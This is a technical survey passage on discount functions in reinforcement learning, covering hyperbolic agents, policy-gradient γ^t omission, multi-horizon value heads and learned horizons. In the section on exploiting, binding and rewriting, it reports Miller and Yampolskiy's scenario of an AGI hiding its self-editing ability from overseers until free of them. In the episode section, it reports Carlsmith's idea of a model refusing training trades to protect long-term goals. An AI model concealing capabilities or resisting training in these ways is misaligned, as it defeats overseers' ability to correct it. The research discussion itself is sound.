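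If the weights must be multiplicative and also depend only on delay, they must be exponential. An algorithm can drop the delay requirement and keep the recursion. The episode-scored learner's weights allow this because they are attached to dates. From day t to the next day, the weight is multiplied by (1 + 0.25t)/(1.25 + 0.25t), which is 0.80 on day 0 and 0.93 on day 10. *A Model-Free Universal AI* gives Bellman equations for dated weights of this general kind. The drawback, as Ko and Huh note, is that the best policy then depends on the time as well as the situation. So the recursion builds in time consistency, and using the same γ at every step also builds in stationarity.

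This tells us little about whether optimization favours time-consistent agents, because a program that can only represent consistent values will produce a consistent agent whatever its environment rewards. That limit does affect which agents people find easy to build. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) reports very little progress in getting continuous-time reinforcement learning to find equilibrium policies. Skalse and Abate give one reason why sophisticated policies are awkward to learn. In some environments, no table of action values picks out exactly the sophisticated policies, and an equal mixture of two such policies may not be sophisticated itself. A naive agent avoids this difficulty because it only needs to plan again at every step.

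### The missing γ^t

Policy-gradient methods skip the value recursion, or use it only as an aid, and adjust the policy directly in whatever direction raises the return. For a return discounted from the start of the episode, the exact direction is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ γ^t ψ(S_t, A_t) Q(S_t, A_t) ],

where the sum runs over the steps t of the episode. Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, ψ for the change in them that makes the chosen action more likely, and Q for the discounted return that follows the action, counted from step t. The factor γ^t converts that value back to the start of the episode.

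Common implementations leave out the explicit γ^t weighting. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO and SAC, and found that all eight omit it. Only one of the eight accompanying papers pointed this out. The usual reasons for the omission are stability and less noisy updates, according to *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023). With γ = 0.99, the factor would also reduce the weight of a decision at step 500 to about 0.007, so the agent would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode.

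Dropping γ^t means discounting from the time of each decision, as the replanner does, instead of from day 0, but this is far less serious under exponential discounting. With γ = 0.9, waiting on day 10 beats taking the $50 by about 2.5 when discounted to day 10 and by 0.87 when discounted to day 0, so the policy moves towards waiting either way. With the hyperbolic function, the same change turns a gain of 3.49 into a loss of 10. For an exponential learner, dropping γ^t changes only how much each decision counts relative to the others, which matters when the same parameters control several decisions, as they do in a neural network.

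Nota and Thomas prove that the shortened update need not be the gradient of anything. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 if it picks the right action at two successive steps. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities of doing so, each with its own parameter. The discounted return is γp₁p₂. Write p₁′ and p₂′ for the rates at which the probabilities change with their parameters. The shortened update pushes the two parameters by

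γ p₁′ p₂ and p₁ p₂′.

If the two pushes were the partial derivatives of some function, the derivative of the first push with respect to the second parameter would equal the derivative of the second push with respect to the first. These derivatives are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, so the update is not the gradient of any function unless γ = 1. The agent in this example still learns the right actions because both pushes are positive.

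In another of their examples, γ = 0 and a single parameter sets the probability of choosing action A over action B in every situation. At the first step, the reward is 1 for A and −1 for B. At the second step, it is −2 for A and 2 for B. At the third step, the agent receives 100 if it chose A at the second step and −100 if it chose B. The exact gradient for γ = 0 depends only on the first step's reward, so it favors A, which is also best in the long run. The shortened update uses the immediate reward for each of the first two decisions and weights them equally. Because the second step's rewards are twice as large and favor B, the agent learns always to choose B. This gives it the worst possible discounted and undiscounted returns, −1 and −99.

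*Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) describes the underlying fault in the update, which accounts for how changing the policy affects the value of each situation but does not properly account for how it affects which situations the agent reaches.

In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas explain that their theorem covers only updates summed over an episode, using data from the current policy and exact action values. PPO optimizes a surrogate objective computed on a fixed batch of data, and SAC reuses old data and adds a bonus for randomness, so the theorem does not directly apply to either. Methods that omit the γ^t factor often work well, and Nota and Thomas say that the reason is still unknown.

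Whether γ describes the agent's preferences depends largely on whether its decisions share parameters. If each situation has its own parameters, the omission changes the size of each update but not its direction, and γ remains a fair description of how the agent trades one reward against another. In a network where decisions compete, γ may not be a fair description. The agent that learned to choose B was trained with a discount of 0, yet it gives up 2 at the first step to gain 4 at the second. Someone who fitted a discount function to its choices would conclude that it gives a reward at the next step more than half the weight of an immediate one, and a reward at the step after that almost none.

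### Exploiting, binding and rewriting

Economists and philosophers instead argue for consistency on the grounds that a reversing agent loses money. Suppose the replanner starts with a claim to $50 on day 10. On day 0, a trader offers to swap it for a claim to $80 on day 14, for a $3 fee. The agent accepts because it values the $80 claim at $17.78 and the $50 claim at $14.29, a difference of more than $3. On day 10, the trader offers to take back the $80 claim for $50 at once, less a $9 fee. The agent accepts again because it now values the $80 claim at $40, less than the $41 it would receive. It ends up with the $50 it was due anyway, minus $12 in fees.

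A sophisticated agent with the same curve would refuse the day-0 swap because it would foresee the second one, so this trader punishes lack of foresight rather than inconsistency. Selection by total money doesn't single out consistent agents either. Without the trader, the replanner and a perfectly consistent exponential agent with γ = 0.85 both earn $50, while any agent that waits earns $80. This kind of selection rewards patience, and it rewards consistency itself only where changing one's mind costs money, as it does for the naive agent that pays for a gym membership and then goes home.

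Markets can also make an inconsistent agent look consistent. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially at that rate. Suppose a bank offers the replanner a rate of 1% a day. On day 10, the promise of $80 in four days lets it borrow about $76.90 immediately, so it has no reason to take the $50. It will choose the $80 on every date. It may still spend the borrowed money at once, against its earlier wishes, but a test that offered only sums of money would not reveal this.

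Miller and Yampolskiy mainly consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that knows its preferences will change. Such an agent has reason to treat its later selves as other agents whose behavior it would like to improve. If it can edit its own utility function, it can replace the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the edit. With our k of 0.25, the new weight is 1/(1 + 0.25(t + m)). On day 10, a replanner that had made this change on day 0 would still value the two payments at 14.29 and 17.78, so it would wait.

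The preference an agent locks in depends on when it rewrites itself. An agent that first gains this ability on day 9 values the $50 at $40 and the $80 at $35.60, so it would lock in a preference for the $50. Rewriting makes an agent consistent from then on, but it preserves the preferences the agent has that day.

The agent could also bind its later self without changing its preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce the later self's intelligence, resources or information, so that following the old plan becomes safer. This works badly if the later self will face situations that the earlier one could not foresee.

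They give six reasons why an AGI might leave its preferences alone, at least for a while. Its creators may have blocked it from editing them, or it may object to being changed. It may find it easier to bind itself to a plan than to edit its preferences. It may want to hide its ability to make the edit from its overseers until it is free of them. If it were racing to spread through an expanding universe, spending even a few nanoseconds on the edit could lose it resources. And if it expects to travel near the speed of light or close to a black hole, "time since the edit" has no single meaning. Some of these reasons are remote, but the first two could apply to ordinary systems. An agent with foresight has a motive to become time-consistent, but whether it acts on that motive depends on its other options and goals.

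Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that if an AGI's utility function emerges unpredictably, it will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, since most ways of discounting are. This argument is weak because training does not pick discount functions at random, and it can produce consistent behavior even from a time-inconsistent function, as the episode-scored learner shows.

### Choices that training leaves open

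The pressure towards consistency acts only on choices that the agent faces in training. If the episode-scored learner always faces its choice on day 10, the rules "wait" and "wait unless it is before day 3" earn identical scores. Training therefore doesn't determine what the learner will do if offered the $50 on day 0. The learner also never has to state a plan on day 0, so training never rewards a match between stated plans and later actions. A language model might carry out long tasks without changing its plans and still give inconsistent answers about money, if its training never scored such answers.

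Even consistent behavior can fit more than one preference. An agent that waits on day 10 may be patient or resolute, or it may be impatient but get some reward from waiting itself.

Skalse and Abate show that this last possibility is a general problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 50 now or wait one step. Waiting might bring nothing at first and 80 at the next step, or it might bring 64 immediately and nothing later. If the agent's weight on the next step is 0.8, waiting is worth 64 either way, so its behavior can't distinguish the two cases. But for a more impatient agent with the same rewards and a weight of 0.5, waiting is worth 40 in the first case and 64 in the second, so it would take the 50 in the first case and wait in the second.

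The theorem covers resolute, naive and sophisticated agents that usually, though not always, choose the better action. It applies in any environment that is guaranteed to end and in which at least one action affects what happens next. For any reward function and any two discount functions that weight the next step differently, there is a second reward function that produces the same behavior as the first under one discount function but different behavior under the other. So even an observer who knows an agent's hyperbolic curve exactly and has unlimited data may be unable to say what a patient agent with the same goals would do.

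The theorem concerns what can be inferred from behavior in one environment. A researcher who controls the payments and can offer them at many dates can infer more, provided that the agent's choices depend only on the payments and their timing. It is uncertain whether a trained network meets that condition.

### Past the end of the episode

Training on a score can only determine how much an agent values the rewards that the score counts. If episodes last 20 days, an agent that cares about nothing after day 20 can earn the same score as one that cares about day 25 as much as day 15, as long as the second agent never gives up reward within the episode for reward after day 20.

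In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith locates this limit by distinguishing the unit that developers call an episode from the incentivized episode, the span over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because no update can respond to what happens after training ends. It may be much shorter, and it need not match the developers' label. Even if someone treats each token of a language model's output as an episode, the usual training design still rewards computation that helps to predict later tokens.

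A model may nevertheless acquire goals that extend further in time. Carlsmith's example is a model trained to collect gold coins in ten minutes. "Get coins in the next ten minutes" and "get coins over all time" can earn the same reward, and Carlsmith thinks training might produce the second goal because goals may not come with time limits by default. The model might also measure time in units such as clicks or tokens, and learn a limit of 100 clicks that does not correspond to a fixed amount of calendar time.

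However, training penalizes a long-term goal whenever it reduces reward within the episode. Developers can increase this penalty by offering the model more coins later in exchange for coins now, and training it not to accept. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with long-term goals might refuse the trade to protect them, and its refusal would look like impatience.

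Longer episodes do not remove this limit. If episodes last a month, training directly shapes how the model weighs rewards within that month, but not how it weighs rewards over the following year. Carlsmith still thinks long episodes make longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences, but he calls part of this intuition hazy and hard to justify.

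Developers can also account for what happens after a short episode ends by scoring the episode on its predicted results, such as next year's profit. The forum post *Non-myopia stories* describes how a model could learn to forecast those results itself and choose actions accordingly. In that case, the evaluator's discounting of the future becomes part of the score.

Selection between training runs is another way past the limit. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested it with an agent that repeatedly chooses to cooperate with its next-step self or to defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, and always defecting averages −0.5. With a training discount of γ = 0, the agent should ignore the next step and defect, and under a plain policy-gradient algorithm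 it almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The inner algorithm still used γ = 0, but cooperation became common, especially in large populations. An agent would cooperate for the sake of the later reward only if it weighted the next step above 0.5. The outer loop had therefore selected behavior that no one could have inferred from the training discount.

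Part of the explanation is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner algorithm does. But cooperation also appeared when the outer loop intervened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that in this case the loop exploits a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit.

They found that the correlation can be enough without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running value for each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0. When an agent mostly cooperates, its cooperation usually follows cooperation and gets a reward of 0. When it mostly defects, its defection usually follows defection and gets −0.5. The running averages don't separate the effect of the current action from that of the previous one, so cooperation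 can look about as good as defection. These agents act as if they cared about the next step without having learned anything about its value.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner collects the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to near the original level in most settings, though cooperation still reached about 20% with ten learners and an outer step after every move. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop had sped up changes in users' interests.

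Few developers use population-based training in exactly this form, but most compare training runs and keep the settings that work best. *Non-myopia stories* also counts this as an outer loop and leaves open whether it selects strongly enough to matter. Carlsmith expects this selection to be weak compared with gradient descent. It could still affect the training discount, which researchers often tune for results. If they judge the finished agents by undiscounted reward over long runs, they will tend to keep the values of γ that produce patient behavior, whatever discount the algorithm nominally optimizes.

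## Experiments: agents built to value rewards hyperbolically or over many horizons

Several groups have deliberately built agents that discount hyperbolically. To do so they had to work around temporal-difference learning, the standard way to learn values one step at a time from the Bellman equation. *Don't Let Me Do That!*, a paper on models of precommitment, explains the method. Each time the agent moves from a situation s to the next situation s′ and receives a reward r, it computes a prediction error,

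δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and moves V(s) a small way in the direction of δ.

Like the Bellman equation with a fixed γ, this rule needs exponential discounting, because it uses the single number V(s′) to summarize every reward from the next step on. Suppose a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.25 will receive either $40 at the next step or $80 four steps after that. V(s′) is 40 in both cases, but the $40 is worth $32 now and the $80 is worth $35.56. A learner that has stored only V(s′) therefore can't compute the correct present value.

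### Many small learners

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, used a population of exponential learners to build a model of animal learning that makes hyperbolic choices, as animals often do. Their agent contains many of these learners, called micro-agents, each with its own table of values and its own discount factor, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the micro-agents' values for each option and chooses options in proportion to the totals. With this even spread, the average discount at delay t is 1/(1 + t), as in Jackson and Yariv's large group, so the agent as a whole should be hyperbolic with k = 1.

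Kurth-Nelson and Redish checked this with a procedure that the psychologist James Mazur devised for animals. The agent chooses between a small reward after one delay and a larger reward after another, and the experimenter adjusts one delay until the agent picks both equally often. Repeating this for many delays and plotting the larger reward's delay against the smaller's gives a line whose slope distinguishes exponential from hyperbolic discounting. With rewards of $50 and $80, an exponential agent with γ = 0.85 is indifferent when the $80 comes about 2.9 days after the $50, however far off both are, so the slope is 1. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.25 is indifferent when the delay of the $80 is 1.6 times the delay of the $50, plus 2.4 days, so the slope is 80/50, the ratio of the rewards. In the simulations, the slope matched the ratio of the rewards.

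Their next test compared four designs and showed why each micro-agent needs its own values. A programmer can represent a ten-step wait as one state that lasts ten steps or as a chain of ten one-step states, and the discount should be the same either way because the wait is the same.

| Design | One long state | Chain of ten states |
|---|---|---|
| One learner, exponential rule | Exponential | Exponential |
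| One learner, hyperbolic rule | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
| Many discount factors, one shared value table | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
| Many discount factors, separate value tables | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |

With k = 1, a hyperbolic rule applied once to a ten-step wait leaves 1/11 of the reward's value. Applied at each step, it halves the value ten times and leaves about a thousandth. The shared table fails in the same way, because the micro-agents merge their estimates at every step and then all discount the merged number. With separate tables, each micro-agent discounts exponentially along the whole chain, and the agent averages their estimates only once, when it chooses.

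Kurth-Nelson and Redish also varied the distribution of discount factors across micro-agents. The whole agent discounted more slowly when more micro-agents had γ near 1, and faster when more had γ near 0. They note that a mixture of very patient and very impatient micro-agents need not produce a hyperbolic curve. The agent learned the values of states from experience, but the experimenters set its discount curve by choosing the distribution.

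### A hyperbola from a weighted sum

Fedus and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks and to any value of k. They start from Sozou's average over hazard rates and substitute γ = e^(−λ), which turns it into an average over discount factors:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. To check it, multiply w(γ) by γ^t to get (1/k) γ^(1/k + t − 1). Its integral is (1/k)/(1/k + t), which equals 1/(1 + kt). At k = 1 the weight is the same for every γ, as in the micro-agent model. At k = 0.25 it is 4γ³, so the patient discount factors count most.

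An agent's expected return is a sum of discounted rewards, so the weights w(γ) that combine exponential discounts into a hyperbolic one also combine the corresponding value functions. If Q^γ(s, a) is the value, discounted by γ, of taking action a in state s and then following a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value of doing so is ∫ w(γ) Q^γ(s, a) dγ. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can estimate each Q^γ.

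A real network can only learn a limited number of these values, so Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over chosen discount factors:

Q(s, a) ≈ Σ (γ_{i+1} − γ_i) w(γ_i) Q^{γ_i}(s, a).

The choice of discount factors matters a great deal. With k = 0.25, ten evenly spaced factors from 0 to 0.9 give a reward four days away a weight of 0.32 instead of 0.50, because they miss most of the weight near γ = 1. Fedus and colleagues place more of their discount factors near 1, but they set a maximum because learning tends to become unstable as γ approaches 1. They also give an equivalent integral, of γ^(kt), which has a less sharply peaked integrand and was easier to approximate.

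Hyperbolic discounting can also produce infinite values in tasks that never end. The weights 1/(1 + kt) shrink so slowly that a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) proves that raising the hyperbolic function to a power above 1 avoids this when rewards have an upper limit. Fedus and colleagues avoid it by considering only episodes that end.

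### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, a small environment they designed for it. The agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. During training the paths are safe, and the agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.05. In the test there is no discounting, but the agent may die on the way. Each test episode has a constant hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, which the agent cannot observe. By Sozou's result, a path's average reward in the test is its full reward times 1/(1 + 0.05i²), so the agent's hyperbolic values should match the average rewards it receives.

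| Path | Steps | Average payoff in the test | Value at γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| 9 | 81 | 1.78 | 1.16 |
| 15 | 225 | 1.22 | 0.05 |

Paths 4 and 5 tie for best, at 4/1.8 and 5/2.25. The hyperbolic agent estimated the path values with a mean squared error of 0.002. The best exponential agent, with γ = 0.975, had an error of 0.566, and the other exponential agents had errors from 1.461 to 2.809.

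These errors measure predictions rather than choices. The agent with γ = 0.975 picks path 4, and no other path is better. A direct calculation over fifteen paths reproduces its error of 0.566, and about 92% of that error comes from paths 9 to 15, which neither agent would take. The exponential agent would make a worse choice only if the good paths were unavailable. For example, if it could choose only between paths 2 and 9, it would take path 2, although path 9 yields slightly more on average.

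The hyperbolic agent's advantage also depends on having the right k. When Fedus and colleagues set k to 0.1, twice the true value, the agent's error rose to 0.493. At half the true value the error was 0.814, worse than the best exponential agent's, and at four times the true value it was 1.281. They conclude that an agent with the wrong k is still more reliable than an exponential one. That is true of most of the exponential agents they tried, but not always of the one with a well-tuned γ.

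In another test they drew the hazard rate from a uniform distribution with the same mean. The gap nearly closed, with an error of 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for γ = 0.975. Even this small lead may have little to do with the hyperbolic shape, because an exact hyperbolic curve with k = 0.05 has an error of about 0.268 over the same fifteen paths, no better than the exponential one. The agent approximates the hyperbola with a finite sum, which slightly undervalues distant rewards. The exact hyperbola overvalues them under this hazard distribution, so the approximation error happens to help.

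Pathworld therefore confirms that the sum works and that a hyperbolic curve suits an uncertain hazard rate. It gives no evidence that an agent facing such a hazard would learn to discount hyperbolically, because this agent faced no hazard in training and its designers supplied both the shape of the curve and the value of k.

### Atari and the extra prediction task

Fedus and colleagues then tested their method on Atari 2600 games, a common test suite for agents that learn from screen images. Their baseline was Rainbow, a strong agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. Their version, Hyper-Rainbow, processes the screen once and feeds the result to ten small output layers, or heads, each of which estimates action values under a different discount factor. The agent chooses actions using a weighted sum of these estimates. Over three training runs per game, Hyper-Rainbow outscored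 Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games.

Hyper-Rainbow differs from Rainbow in that it learns many value functions and acts on a combination of them. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same set of values but acts only on the head with the largest γ. It did about as well as Hyper-Rainbow, so the improvement over Rainbow must come mostly from learning the extra values, not from choosing hyperbolically.

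Researchers call such extra predictions an auxiliary task. The heads share the layers that process the screen, so those layers have to learn features that help predict both near and distant rewards. An agent that acts on a single exponential value can still benefit from better features. Across the full set of 60 games, Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow on 39, lower on 18 and the same on three. On Seaquest it scored about 65,000, compared with about 11,800 for Rainbow, but on Private Eye it scored about 900, compared with about 21,600. Adding the same task to C51, a simpler agent, helped on nine of ten games.

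The benefit depended on the rest of the agent. Rainbow replays past experiences with large prediction errors more often, and averaging those errors over all the heads seemed to hurt performance on some games. Ranking experiences by the error of the head that discounted future rewards least gave better preliminary results.

The comparison between the two agents reveals less about hyperbolic choice than their names suggest. The published settings are k = 0.01 and a maximum γ of 0.99. In an exact hyperbolic curve with k = 0.01, about 63% of the weight w(γ) belongs to discount factors above 0.99, which the network didn't learn. A reward 100 steps away keeps half its value under the exact curve, but at most 37% under a weighted average of discount factors up to 0.99. At 500 steps, the exact curve gives 17% and the agent's gives at most 0.7%. Acting on the sum therefore made the agent slightly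 less patient than acting on the largest γ, whereas the exact curve would have made it more patient. Fedus and colleagues report a related problem in Pathworld, where lowering the maximum γ from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error from 0.002 to 0.233. The Atari result is good evidence for the auxiliary task, but whether a long hyperbolic tail would help in these games remains untested.

### Would these agents go back on a plan?

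Like the replanner described earlier, all these agents restart the same discount curve at every step, so in principle they will reverse the same preferences.

Whether such an agent foresees the reversal depends on which next action its heads assume during training. Each head learns partly from its own estimate of the next situation's value, which is known as bootstrapping. Its target is r + γ_i Q_i(s′, a′), where a′ is the assumed next action. Every head can assume the action that the whole agent would take, or each can assume the action that is best under its own discount factor.

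Suppose the agent can lock in the $80 on day 0. If all heads compute values from the whole agent's action, they all predict that it will take the $50 on day 10, so the agent would pay for the lock, as the sophisticated agent in the first section would. If each head uses its own best action instead, the heads with γ above 0.889 predict that the agent will wait for the $80, and the rest predict that it will take the $50. The weighted sum of their values is $18.39, more than the lock's value of $17.78, so the agent turns down the lock even when it is free, then takes the $50 on day 10. It is more overconfident than a naive agent, which would value a free lock and its own plan to wait equally.

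Kurth-Nelson and Redish's micro-agents all learn from what the whole agent does, so their model is of the first kind. The formula of Fedus and colleagues also assumes one policy for all discount factors. But they build on ordinary Q-learning, which would give each head its own best action, so the weighted sum would no longer be the value of any single policy.

None of these experiments could have shown a reversal directly. In the adjusting-delay test, the agent presses one lever and then waits, with no chance to switch. Its indifference line implies that it would prefer the larger reward when both are far off and the smaller one when that is close, but nobody offered it the same pair of rewards twice. Pathworld also allows only one decision per episode. In the Atari games, the experimenters recorded scores, which don't show whether an agent abandoned an earlier plan. A direct test would offer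 the agent the choice when both rewards are far off, with a way to commit, and again when the smaller reward is close.

Schultheis and colleagues object that the static value function of Fedus and colleagues cannot model preference reversals. Their objection is compatible with the conclusion above because they are describing a different change. They measure delays from the start of the episode, so their agent becomes more willing to wait as the days pass, like the episode-scored learner when it knows the day. A policy that ignores the date cannot do this, so it goes back on its plans.

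### Keeping the preferences of the first step

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, modify the many-headed agent so that it keeps its starting preferences. Its network receives the time as an input, and all heads assume the same next action. At step t, the weight of head i becomes

w_i γ_i^t / Σ_j w_j γ_j^t,

so the weights shift towards the largest γ as the episode goes on. This is the same calculation that lowers a survivor's estimate of the hazard rate. For k = 0.25, the weight function changes from 4γ³ on day 0 to 14γ^13 on day 10. Like the survivor, the agent then waits for the $80.

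They trained this agent on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game, and compared it with four other agents. It had ten heads, k = 0.05 and a maximum γ of 0.999.

| Compared with | Games won, of 50 | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic weights that restart at every step | 39 | 18.1% |
| The same, with the time as an input | 33 | 8.0% |
| Ten heads, acting on the largest γ | 36 | 17.0% |
| One head, γ = 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |

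The second row is the fairest comparison, because both agents observe the time. The median gain there is less than half of the gain in the first row. Moghimi and colleagues attribute this remaining gain to time consistency.

Patience could also explain it. The agent with restarting weights discounts steeply throughout the game. On an exact hyperbolic curve with k = 0.05, it always gives a reward 100 steps away a weight of 0.17, whereas the consistent agent gives such a reward about 0.84 at step 500. Game scores count late points as much as early ones, so they favor the more patient agent. The agent that acts on the largest γ is patient from the start and still loses on 36 games, which counts against this explanation, but its losses could also come from not having the time as an input. Testing a patient exponential agent that has this input would help show whether patience is the cause.

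Moghimi and colleagues also look for preference reversals in a simulated investment problem. An agent saves for two goals, one halfway through and one at the end, and the later goal is worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 achieved the early goal in 44% of runs, compared with 28% for an exponential agent with γ = 0.99. They interpret the difference as impatience and preference reversal, but impatience alone is enough to explain it. Rewards arrive on only two dates, and the hyperbolic agent gives the later one 0.7 times the weight of the earlier. An exponential agent with γ = 0.977 gives them the same relative weight and would have the same best policy.

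The dissertation *Non-exponential reward discounting in deep reinforcement learning* adds a second parameter to the discount curve, for sensitivity to delay, and studies whether hyperbolic discounting helps groups of agents cooperate. Here too, the designer chooses the family of curves. Moghimi and colleagues suggest that agents could instead learn how much weight to give each horizon. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about adapting horizons.

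## Experiments: agents and brains that set their own horizons

An agent can learn its own horizon only if there is some standard for judging one horizon better than another. For the artificial agents below, the designer sets that standard, which usually gives more weight to later rewards than the learned horizon does.

### Tuning γ during training

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, treated γ as one more number for training to adjust. The agent first updates its network on one batch of experience, using a return discounted by the current γ. The program then scores the updated policy on a second batch, using a fixed reference discount γ′. Because the update is a differentiable function of γ, the program can work out how a slightly different γ in the first step would have changed the score in the second. If θ′ stands for the network's parameters after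 the update and J′ for the score, γ moves in the direction of

dJ′/dγ = (∂J′/∂θ′) × (dθ′/dγ).

Only γ changes during training, while the designer fixes γ′. If γ settles at 0.9 when γ′ is 0.995, this means that updates made with 0.9 were better at producing behavior that scores well at 0.995, not that the agent has stopped valuing distant rewards.

Xu and colleagues show this with a small prediction problem in which a steady reward of 0.1 alternates with a random reward that averages zero. They set γ′ = 1, so the score didn't discount later rewards, and let each state have its own γ. The method learned a low γ in the noisy states and a high one in the others, because cutting the sum short at a noisy step keeps the noise from swamping the small steady rewards.

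They also tested the method on 57 Atari games, where a score of 100% matches a human player. In games that began from positions reached by human players, the median score was 144% with γ fixed at 0.99 and 233% with a tuned γ and γ′ = 0.99. Fixing γ at 0.995 gave 212%, so much of that gain did not require learning γ. Tuning γ with γ′ = 0.995 raised the score to 268%. The network also needed the current γ as an input, because otherwise its value estimates lagged behind as γ changed. Without that input, the score fell to 183%, worse than with γ fixed at 0.995. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the method as learning a measure of how much each action influences later results, which differs from learning how much those results matter.

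### Why a short horizon can help a patient learner

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation discount, which defines how well a policy does, from the guidance discount, which the agent uses when it plans. A planner that has estimated its environment from limited data often does better when the guidance discount is smaller than the evaluation discount.

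For example, suppose action A pays 1 now and action B pays 3 two steps later. After that the two lead to equally good futures, but the agent doesn't know this. It has estimated the difference between them at every later step from a few trial runs, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. B is better under an evaluation discount of 0.99, and the agent picks the wrong action this often:

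| Guidance discount | B's true advantage over A | Standard deviation of the error | Chance of wrongly picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.29 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 1.43 | 1.03 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 1.94 | 3.51 | 29% |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent undervalues the reward of 3. At 0.99 it values that reward almost correctly but also adds up errors from a hundred or so later steps. With a hundred times as much data, the errors would be a tenth as large and the agent would almost never go wrong at 0.99.

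Jiang and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting. If the rewards are fixed and γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal however the environment behaves, provided that no two actions tie. The number of policies that could be optimal grows with γ, and with ten states and two actions it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible ones. A larger set gives the planner more chances to pick a policy that merely suits the errors in its data. They prove that, with high probability, the loss is at most

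R(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n)),

where R is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, n is the number of samples of each action in each state, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term falls as γ approaches the evaluation discount, and the second rises with γ but shrinks with more data. The bound gives the direction of the effect better than its size. For γ_eval = 0.99 no policy can lose more than 100R, and at γ = 0.9 the first term alone is already 90R.

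Their experiments show that the effect can be large. They generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and evaluated every policy with a discount of 0.99. On average, the best guidance discount was below 0.65 at every dataset size they tried, from 5 to 50 ten-step runs, and it rose with more data. Limited computation had a similar effect. When a search program had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations, an intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth grew with the number of simulations.

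*POMRL* (2022) finds that accurate prior knowledge of the environment also lengthens the best horizon. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), however, notes that a low γ does harm in some settings, and that its benefit depends partly on how evenly the data cover the environment. It also cites David Blackwell's 1962 result that every finite environment has some threshold for γ above which planning always gives a policy with the best possible average reward. Where that threshold is low, an agent with a modest γ behaves just like a perfectly patient one. But *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) notes that a handful of states can make the threshold very high.

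### Ten horizons and a learned gate

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, by Manoosh Samiei, Doina Precup and Paul Masset (July 2026), describes an agent that learns how to combine horizons. It keeps ten value tables with discount factors from 0.5 to 1. The effective horizons of the first nine roughly double from 2 steps to 512, and the tenth is unlimited. All ten tables learn from the combined agent's behavior. A small gating network sets the tables' weights for each state, whereas Fedus and colleagues fixed the weights of their sum in advance. The agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted value.

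The gate learns from an undiscounted target. Every 50 steps, the program samples stored experience and computes, for each step in the sample,

δ = r + Q_mix(s′) − Q_mix(s),

where Q_mix is the weighted value, averaged in s′ over the actions the agent might take next. If δ is positive, the mixture's estimate was too low, and the gate shifts weight towards tables with higher values. If δ is negative, it shifts weight towards tables with lower ones.

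Samiei and colleagues first ran agents with a single fixed horizon to find out which horizons suited which rewards. In a foraging task, the agent collects 40 items scattered around two points on a grid. A horizon of 16 steps worked best when the items lay close to those points, and 32 steps worked best when they were more spread out. Reducing the number of items per cluster from 20 to 2 also favored longer horizons.

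They then gave the ten-table agent three tasks in sequence, with 4,000 episodes of each, and repeated the sequence with ten random seeds.

| Task | Rewards | Best fixed horizon | Where the gate put most weight |
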